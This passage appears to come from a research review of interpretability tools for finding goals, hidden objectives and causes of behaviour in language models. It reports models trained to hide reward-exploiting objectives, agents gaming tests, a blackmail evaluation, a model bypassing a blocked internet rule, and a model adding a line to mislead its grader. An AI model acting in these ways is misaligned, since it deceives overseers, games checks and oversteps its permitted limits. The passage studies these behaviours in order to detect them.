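To make these graphs, the researchers first built a more readable substitute for the model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to reproduce what Claude's neurons compute using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept the attention patterns Claude had computed for the prompt and added an error term for everything the transcoder failed to reproduce.

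The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They discarded those that contributed little and grouped the rest by meaning. The resulting graph describes the stand-in for Claude, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, they changed the same features in Claude and compared the effects with those the graph predicted.

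In the main example, Claude had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme at the end, as a model that produces one token at a time could do. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features, which promoted the final word. The "rabbit" features also promoted "like", three words earlier, through features for comparisons.

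When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. When they suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, "green" became a likely ending although it doesn't rhyme. These changes had an effect only when the researchers made them at the line break. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. In one, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote about "a lone white rabbit" instead of "the peaceful night".

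Within this line, the word "like" passes the test for a sub-goal, because it helped lead up to "rabbit" and Claude dropped the comparison when "rabbit" was no longer the target. The features also usefully explain this output, since someone who knows about them can predict how the line will change.

However, the method works for only some outputs. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either Claude didn't plan or the transcoder lacked features for the planned words. Across all the types of prompt they tried, they gained a satisfying insight from attribution graphs about a quarter of the time, and the published cases come from that quarter. They also typically suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original strength, which is a larger change than ablation and may produce unusual activations.

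Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, note that the original evidence was a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using difference-in-means vectors instead of a transcoder. One vector contrasted the ends of lines that rhyme with "pain" with the ends of lines that rhyme with "sick". They added 1.5 times the vector at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

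They also checked whether the models chose words in the middle of the line to lead up to the rhyme. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in a new last word. Even with no sign that the text was a poem, all the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than they would by chance. Planning over a dozen words therefore seems to be common, even in small models. But a planned rhyme lasts for only one line, and a model could plan rhymes without pursuing any goal from one conversation to the next.

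### A model with a planted goal

Researchers have studied stable goals by training them into models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models. Because researchers know the goal of such a "model organism", they can check whether their methods find it.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a model whose training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, political discussions that urge the user to vote, and poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then trained the model to act on some of these biases, but never on others, such as the one about poems. They also penalized it for mentioning the biases, so that it would not reveal its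 objective when asked.

This training also made the model more likely to act on the biases it had not practised, and on new ones it first met in the prompt. This fits a general strategy of writing whatever reward models favour, and a list of learned habits would not explain it. Such a strategy is much closer to a stable goal than a planned rhyme is. The model also met half of the test for a sub-goal, since it took up a new behaviour once that behaviour served the goal. To test the other half, one could tell the model that reward models no longer favour chocolate and see whether it stops recommending chocolate.

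Marks, Treutlein and colleagues then ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, using several techniques, including SAEs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that teams could find the objective by looking at which features were active, even though the model had learned to conceal it.

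The game shows that people can discover a hidden objective without knowing it in advance, and that SAE features can help them. Because the teams also had other tools, three successes out of four don't show how much the SAEs added. The task was also easier than looking for unknown flaws in an ordinary model, because the teams were looking for something the organizers had planted and the training documents described it explicitly. Those descriptions gave the model a distinct concept for an SAE to find, whereas a goal that arises during ordinary training may not be described.

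Lindsey and colleagues later traced the objective's effects in the same model, this time knowing what it was. They trained a new transcoder on ordinary text and the fictional documents, but not on chats. One of its features was active almost only in passages about the fictional study or its biases. Yet the feature was active on all 100 short questions they gave the model in chat format. Without the chat format, it was active on one of them, a request for a poem.

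By the distinctions used earlier, this feature started as a concept, and training connected it to the model's role as an assistant. The researchers then suppressed it together with several related features:

| Output | Normal frequency | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| A verse about the poem, after a one-line poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advice to call the emergency number, after a list of law schools | 42% | 6% |
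| Advice to vote, after the same list | 56% | 0% |

The model was never trained to write the verse or give the emergency advice, so the features represent something more general than the trained habits. However, the law school figures come from 50 sampled replies to a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues chose the features because they appeared related to the biases.

When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer. It came mainly from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, which now promoted "chocolate" directly. The model had shown this bias repeatedly in training and had apparently acquired a habit as well as a goal. But suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

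A successful ablation can therefore show that an output depended on a goal even though a habit contributed more. If the habit were slightly stronger, the model might keep recommending chocolate after learning that doing so no longer earns reward. Someone who saw only its replies might then conclude that the model valued chocolate for its own sake.

### Other planted behaviours

AuditBench repeats the auditing game on a larger scale, with language models in place of the human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each version of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to them when they are wrong, or trying to get them emotionally attached. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which gave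 56 models in total.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the audited model and usually had one additional tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool had another model write many varied passages, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

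Tools that read or changed activations were less useful. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the investigator's success rate averaged 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% without them. On models that had received the stricter training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools on average. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model.

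SAEs did make a large difference in one case. The investigator found a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, but in 8 of 16 after seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government. Two tools that don't use activations led to success in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, a model cheated on programming tests, and the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator saw these features but asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Even with relevant features, an investigator still has to form the right hypothesis.

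These results make the auditing game look less representative. Sheshadri and colleagues based their document training on the method used for the game, and models trained on documents were the easiest to audit. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and received the stricter training. The comparison with the game is imperfect because the game's model also went through reinforcement learning, and human teams may use SAE features better than Haiku did.

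AuditBench also tested whether the investigator could identify a behaviour, which doesn't establish that the model has a goal. It describes one behaviour as the model secretly wanting users to become attached to it. The investigator found this reliably through ordinary chat, because the model tried to form emotional connections in its normal replies. That doesn't show whether the model would stop if attachment no longer served some further purpose, or whether it would try other means if its usual ones failed. A model trained on thousands of such conversations could have learned only a habit of replying this way, without having attachment as a goal.

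### Traces left by the training method

Planted behaviours may be easy to find partly because training them in leaves traces in the model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were made from. They ran both versions of each model on the openings of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. This difference should have revealed little if training had affected only relevant conversations, but it contained clearly readable traces of the finetuning.

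The difference between the two versions of a model revealed the subject of the training. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When steered with the difference, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about cat coffee. An investigator based on GPT-5 that was given this information and could send five prompts to both versions identified the general training objective for 91% of the trained models. Without the information, it identified the objective for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

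Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by representing baking all the time, even on texts about other subjects. In support of this, removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their training texts but improved predictions on ordinary text in two of three models. Training a model broadly for chat left few or no traces. Adding one unrelated text for every training text made the objectives much harder to identify, though in some models it also weakened the planted belief.

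This gives another reading of the feature that was active in all 100 chats. Lindsey and colleagues took it as a sign that training had made the reward-model biases part of the assistant's character. But a model whose later training was almost entirely about pleasing reward models might represent those biases all the time for the same reason that a baking model represents baking. The suppression results show that the feature affected the model's replies, but not that a goal acquired in ordinary training would be equally visible.

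Szablewski and colleagues tested more directly whether visibility depends on the training method. They gave small models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed the quirk about equally often. In the most realistic version, they worked the quirk into the preference data the developer had originally used to train the model. They made further versions by training a fresh model on the replies of one that already had the quirk.

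They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using these oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's replies. For the most realistic version, the figure was 10.8%. Three other methods of reading the activations also gave very different results for different training methods, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another. The main results leave out SAEs because they produced so little useful information.

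Equally strong behaviours can therefore be easy or hard to find in the activations, depending on how the model learned them. Many published successes come from a few convenient training methods, so they probably overstate how well the same tools would find a goal that emerged in ordinary training. The evidence is limited to small models and quirks that aren't goals, but it is consistent with AuditBench's results for much larger models.

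Researchers don't agree on how to make model organisms more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible. Szablewski and colleagues tested this in eight comparisons. The quirk became harder for the activation oracles to find in two, easier in two, and stayed about as hard to find in four. *How to train your model organism* (2026) advises against mixing in chat data and recommends training on pairs of better and worse replies instead. It reports that its measures of realism correlate with how easily auditors find the planted flaw, but it doesn't show that one causes the other.

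### Reward hacking

Studies of reward hacking come closer to examining goals that nobody deliberately gave a model, because reinforcement learning can produce reward hacking unintentionally. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model has a goal of getting high scores or has learned a few tricks that work.

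*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tracks, through training, three directions that might be related to reward hacking: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator, and awareness of being evaluated. The researchers built each direction from 60 pairs of similar sentences on subjects other than coding, so that it would not depend on programming vocabulary. The directions correctly classified all 20 held-out pairs. This shows that the models represent these concepts when they process such sentences, but it does not show that the directions detect a model's own shortcuts. The researchers describe the directions as correlates of hacking.

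*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for reward hacking itself. The researchers fine-tuned one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained SAEs and a classifier on their activations. Both versions received the same prompts, so the classifier can't rely on differences between prompts. But it could still rely on any trace that the narrow training left in the activations, including traces unrelated to whether a given reply is a hack. A better test would compare hacked and honest replies from the same version. The researchers also trained the model to reward hack deliberately, so the study provides little evidence about goals that arise unintentionally.

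Scherbakov and colleagues cite *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations during LLM Evaluations* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) as an example of practical monitoring with internal readings. Their own study used their map to follow three models that nobody had trained to reward-hack.

### Coding agents on impossible tasks

Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it worked as coding agents in a small repository. The agents could list, read and write files, run the tests, submit their work or give up. In one task, a test required a speed that no solution could reach. In the other, a test contradicted the written specification, so an agent that followed the specification could never pass all the tests. Each model attempted each task 32 times.

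In Qwen3-8B, the readings for sycophancy and confirmation bias rose on turns when the agent ran the tests and fell when it then edited a file. In Llama, the readings for confirmation bias and accepting shortcuts followed the same cycle. Other readings drifted over the whole attempt, and the reading for fear rose in all three models.

The cycle has simpler explanations than Qwen wanting approval from the tests. Concluding that it wanted approval would repeat the inference from an approval feature to approval-seeking, in a setting with no user to please. Running the tests takes a short command, while editing a file means writing code, and many features could differ between these two kinds of text whatever the agent is trying to do. The sycophancy direction also shares much of its content with general tone and with neighbouring directions. A reading could rise because the agent is announcing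 that its solution should now work, which resembles the agreeable language in the stories about flatterers.

The way the researchers calculated the readings also limits what they show. For each attempt, they subtracted the feature's average reading over all the tokens the model had written, then divided by the standard deviation:

z = (c − μ) / σ

If the average cosine is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, a cosine of 0.03 gives a z-score of 1, although the activation still barely points along the feature. A rise on test runs means the sycophancy reading was higher than usual for that attempt, but it could still have been very low throughout. The curves also average all attempts that reached a given turn, and the researchers labelled each turn with the most common action, so the average for a "test run" includes some agents that were doing something else. With 1,036 features to choose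 from, one would also expect some to follow almost any regular cycle.

The main limitation of the coding-agent study is that it reports readings without any intervention. In the same paper, the researchers did intervene when studying jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request. Adding strings of apparently meaningless characters to harmful requests shifted the activations towards features such as harmful content, proxy objectives and gaming a preference model. When the researchers steered Qwen against the shifted features, the average score for harmful compliance fell from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 for random directions. In Llama, it fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. This is some evidence that the features help cause harmful compliance, and the paper doesn't yet have similar evidence for the sycophancy readings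 in the coding agents.

Researchers could first give the same agents a version of the task with tests that a correct solution can pass. If the sycophancy feature still becomes more active whenever an agent runs the tests, the pattern comes from ordinary testing and editing. If this happens only on the impossible tasks, researchers could suppress the feature during test runs and count how often the agent then rewrites the tests, returns hard-coded answers or gives up. They could also tell the agent that only the written specification matters and that nobody will look at the test results. If the agent was trying to pass the tests as a means of completing the task, it should then stop trying to pass the impossible one.

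## Whether reading features helps explain a given output

The curves from the coding agents show which features rose and fell, but not whether seeing them helps someone better understand a particular action. Testing that requires a standard for judging explanations.

Yanda Chen and colleagues argued in 2023 that a good explanation of a model's output should help an observer predict what the model would do if the input were different, a standard called counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. An observer with the right explanation can predict what the model would answer without her remark. It should answer "Canberra" if it had agreed because she said so, but still "Sydney" if it doesn't know the capital.

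The value of an explanation is then the improvement it brings:

value = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If an observer who has read only the conversation correctly predicts the effects of 70 out of 100 edits, and also reading the explanation raises this to 76, the explanation adds 6 percentage points of accuracy.

This definition doesn't require a true account of what happens inside the model, because a list of past experiments could help an observer just as much. A true explanation has no value if it repeats what the observer could see anyway, so the value depends on the observer as well as the explanation. The test also covers only causes that someone can change in the input, so it is hard to apply to, for example, a belief the model holds whatever the user writes.

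### From an odd mistake to a tested cause

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used this standard to evaluate tools that read activations. All four researchers had helped develop one of the tools they tested, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. They needed many behaviours that nobody had planted, with evidence of what caused each one. To collect these, they built an automated four-step pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

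The pipeline first runs a model on several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 replies to each. One prompt, given to Gemma-3-27B, was a request to explain a 50-line animation script. A function in the script, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) adds 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9 and returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that it returned 2 to 9.

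In the second step, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and rates how unexpected the behaviours in them are. It sends behaviours that score at least 3 out of 5 and occur in at least 30% of the replies to the next step. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model uses to count the behaviour from then on. Here the question was roughly whether the reply treats max as the top of the range, and the answer was yes for 26 of the 30 replies.

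This screening took the most manual work. When given only a scoring guide, Opus picked dull and repetitive behaviours, so the researchers repeatedly revised its instructions and examples. The study therefore covers behaviours that Opus and the researchers picked out as odd, which may not be typical of the models.

Next, an agent based on Opus edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and counts again. When it renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. Further edits narrowed down the cause:

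| Edit | Replies with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

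The agent concluded that names suggesting an upper and a lower bound mislead Gemma. Finally, a judge model scored how well the experiments supported the explanation, and the researchers kept investigations that averaged at least 8 out of 10.

The explanation is persuasive, but the agent's report isn't fully accurate. The agent lists a rival hypothesis as refuted by the request to look for bugs, even though that request halved the rate of the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they graded predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

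### Turning the experiments into a test

The researchers took at most two true and two false claims from each investigation. Each claim describes the behaviour, its normal frequency and one edit, and states that the edit would change the frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15 points, and dropped it otherwise.

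Renaming both parameters changed the frequency by 83 points, so the claim about renaming is true. Adding the comment changed it by about 13 points, so a claim about the comment would be false. Asking Gemma to look for bugs changed it by an amount between the cutoffs for true and false, so a claim about that edit would count as neither. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought each edit was worth trying.

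The gap reduces the influence of chance. When a behaviour occurs in about half of the replies, the difference between two samples of 30 replies has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a measured change of 30 points could easily reflect a true change of 20 or 40. But the gap also excludes moderate effects from the test, along with some complete ones. An edit that eliminates a behaviour seen in 40% of replies is excluded because it changes the frequency by only 40 points.

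The researchers then removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the effect did not recur when they repeated the experiment. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, 682 true and 612 false.

As the transcript-only baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation without access to the model's activations and gave the probability that the claim was true. Other predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools.

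### Tools that put activations into words

When the predictor had the SAE, it selected up to 32 tokens per call and received the 15 most active features at each token, along with their automatically generated labels.

Activation oracles, which Szablewski and colleagues used to search for planted quirks, let the predictor ask its own questions. Researchers train an oracle on activations for which they already know the answer, for instance because an instruction in the conversation told the assistant to talk about quantum mechanics. The oracle then has to generalize to other activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained some oracles with a simple recipe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle made up an unrelated explanation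 about memorable brand names when asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks.

The same researchers introduced natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which need no question. Where an SAE rebuilds an activation from a list of feature strengths, an NLA rebuilds it from a few short paragraphs of text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer V, turns an activation h into a text z. Another copy, the reconstructor R, turns the text back into an activation. Training tries to make this error small:

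‖h − R(z)‖², where z = V(h)

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the reconstructor can recover the activation more closely from the verbalizer's text. The trained NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, but the texts still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA text referred to a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing once. Researchers can check statements about the input by reading the input, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning in the same way.

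The reconstructor also lets researchers steer the model by editing NLA text. They took the text for the end of the line about the carrot, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes, then converted the original and edited versions into activations. Adding the difference between these to Claude Opus 4.6's own activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the texts have some connection to what the model writes next.

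In the CHIVE test, the predictors could only read activations. They could not use steering or activation patching, which can distinguish a cause from a correlate. Karvonen and colleagues excluded these methods because an intervention would approximate the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast. The rule is fair, but it means the result applies only to reading activations.

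### No improvement over the transcript

None of the tools helped. The researchers repeated the test with two other companies' models as the predictor, and in every case the best AUROC came from the transcript alone:

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
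| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

With Opus as the predictor, the researchers also varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. Every setting changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and all the 95% confidence intervals included zero. Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE, so giving a predictor more information can make its predictions worse.

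Poor use of the tools is an unlikely explanation. The researchers revised the instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 optimize the instructions and settings overnight. For short conversations, they also gave the predictor the NLA text for every token, so it couldn't miss anything by choosing the wrong tokens. None of these changes helped. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. An AUROC of about 0.81 leaves room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

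Another objection is that the causes were all in the prompt, where a capable reader could find them. Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, makes this point in a comment on the researchers' post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, and notes that the test by design suits methods that look only at inputs and outputs.

A cause can be visible in the prompt and still be hard to recognize. Asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies. Its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show from the beginning of the list to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. Marks thought a tool might have flagged the show's position as unusually prominent in the activations. On balance, the tools added as much noise as help.

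A reader of the post asked whether such behaviours involve too little processing for a tool to detect. For example, lists of shows in the training text may tend to start with the best one, and the model may just have learned that pattern. If so, tools could do better on behaviours that take more reasoning, but the study contains no evidence that they do.

### Both concepts but not the link

The tools changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims. In an earlier run, an NLA helped with a case in which Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The edit added a requirement that the chatbot answer in natural language. The NLA texts didn't mention that MiniLM can't generate text, so the predictor inferred that the added requirement would have little effect. It lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25, and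 the edit made no difference.

In another case, a user asked what goals streamers on Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool. The NLA texts described famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore treated the default as irrelevant and lowered its probability, from 0.56 to 0.32, that changing the default would stop Gemma looking up xqc. Changing the default did stop the lookup.

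As in the streamer example, the output of all the tools nearly always described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit targeted, but almost never connected them. For 479 claims whose edits changed the behaviour, the researchers checked whether any NLA text that the predictor requested explicitly stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Only three claims (0.6%) had such a text. Searching the texts for every token raised the share to 1.2%.

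Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Judging claims by these hints alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Combining the two improved AUROC by 0.001, so the hints contained little that wasn't already visible in the conversation.

One likely reason is that an activation records what the model computed for one prompt. To say that the parameter names caused the mistake, we also need to know what would have happened with different names. In the earlier worked example, reading both a and b correctly wouldn't reveal that only a affects the reply, because that depends on how the later layers use them.

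Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it. If the activations lack it, researchers would need to examine the model's weights or trace its computation, as they attempt to do with attribution graphs. If the tools are the problem, better training or better use of the tools might be enough.

The missing link also seems to have biased the predictor, which may have taken the lack of a stated cause as evidence that there was none. When the NLA changed the predictor's answer, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so overall accuracy stayed about the same.

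Planted behaviours are easier to identify because an active concept can reveal them even without a causal link to the output. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for concepts that are active when its reply begins but don't appear in the conversation. This may be why NLAs helped an auditing agent find the objective that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had planted. In the CHIVE cases, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, so its presence in the activations was unsurprising.

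### Tools as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of these tools often say that their purpose is to suggest explanations, which researchers then test by other means. The CHIVE test doesn't measure this, because each claim already contains a hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked at four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs to explain a behaviour:

- Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The cause was faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.
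- Opus ignored a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 and reported the right answer, 491. It had already worked out the answer while reading the problem.
- Opus completed the couplet about the carrot. It was already planning a rhyme at the end of the first line.
- Opus repeatedly gave a wrong answer to a mathematics problem although its own working led to the right one. It had memorized the problem with the wrong answer.

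The researchers described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best hypotheses, ten times each. Both models predate the NLA paper, so they couldn't have learned the answers from it. The table gives the number of attempts, out of ten, in which the right cause came first or among the first three:

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first | Opus 4.5: first three |
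|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in another language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring the calculator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

This undermines the idea that the NLA supplied explanations nobody would have thought of, but it is weaker evidence against the tool's usefulness in practice. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which could have influenced the details they included. Researchers would also still have to narrow down a list of three guesses. In the language case, the NLA texts mentioned Russian well before the prompt gave any plausible reason to, which led the researchers to look for a fault in the training data.

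Karvonen and colleagues expect a frontier model to guess roughly the right hypothesis for most odd behaviours within 10 to 100 tries. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the hard part is choosing among the hypotheses, which is the skill the 1,294 claims measured.

Tools could still help scan large numbers of conversations for things nobody had thought to look for. NLAs currently need too much compute to do this on their own, because they generate about 500 tokens per activation. Even in a single conversation, reading every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

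### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Marks wrote that the result had made him think the tools were less useful and reliable. But he expects internal readings to help most where experiments on inputs and outputs are hard to run. His main example is a model that avoids causing serious harm because it internally represents the situation as a test, though its output doesn't mention this. Ideally, researchers would make the test more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but that is difficult when the test is supposed to give the model an opportunity to kill someone. Another example is a dishonest answer that the model internally represents as flawed, though the flaws are too subtle for people to notice.

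Some evidence suggests that NLAs can detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to have it replaced and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so. Its written reasoning in the published example never mentioned a test, but the NLA text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

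One such text is weak evidence, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings varied as they would if they reflected awareness of being tested. They took readings at 50 random tokens in each reply and counted the reply as showing awareness if any of the 50 texts referred to an evaluation. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. More than 5% of replies met it in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned being tested.

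The readings also rose when the researchers steered Opus towards a direction for being tested and fell when they steered it away. The researchers then rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The readings fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

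These three checks are good evidence that the readings track something like a suspicion of being tested, but they don't reliably estimate how strong or common the suspicion is. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which Opus openly mentioned being tested, probably because 50 tokens rarely included the right passage. The checks also don't show that Opus refrained from blackmail because of the suspicion. To establish that, researchers would have to suppress the suspicion and see whether blackmail became more common.

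### A claim in a system card

Companies already publish conclusions from such readings in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says in its executive summary that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It adds that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

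In one case, Mythos 5 needed figures from a public web address. Its instructions forbade direct internet access, and the software environment blocked its first attempt. The card describes what followed as "knowingly bypassing" the rule.

A clearer instruction should have prevented the action if Mythos 5 had misunderstood the rule, but would probably have made little difference if the model understood the rule and broke it anyway. In that case, Anthropic would need another remedy. The claim that the model acted knowingly therefore implies a prediction about how it would respond to a different prompt. The tools failed to improve predictions of this kind in the CHIVE test.

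The evidence was selected in several stages. Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking and other concerns on transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. Claude models sorted and filtered the transcripts with the highest scores. An investigator based on Claude then examined the concerning ones, mainly with an NLA, along with misaligned transcripts from other sources. It was told to look for places where the internal readings didn't match the written reasoning. This is a sensible way to find troubling cases, but it favours striking NLA texts, including false ones.

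Anthropic is more cautious in the card's account of the method than in the card's summary. In the account, Anthropic warns that NLAs can hallucinate, and that the texts alone show that the model associates its situation with a concept but do not establish that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The subtitle of the company's article for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is also less cautious than this account, describing the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

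In the internet case, Mythos 5 had read both the rule and the blocked request. An NLA text about forbidden access could reflect that material without showing that the model had weighed the rule and decided to break it. Someone who read only the transcript might also have concluded that the model knew about the rule. According to the researchers' post, most case studies in system cards don't compare the tools' findings with what a reader could infer from the transcript alone, so how much the tools added is generally unclear. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until experiments support them.

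Anthropic could test whether Mythos 5 knowingly broke the rule by giving it the same task many times with three sets of instructions: the original rule, a more emphatic version, and explicit permission to use the internet. If the model tried to get around the block far less often under the emphatic rule, a misunderstanding would be the better explanation. If it kept trying, and the NLA texts mentioned forbidden access only when the rule was present, the claim that it knowingly broke the rule would be much stronger.

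A related claim has led to an experiment of this kind, but only in a simplified setting. In a case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, the model was supposed to avoid macros, a type of code shortcut, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The NLA texts described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. That description implies that the model wouldn't have added the line if it hadn't expected a grader.

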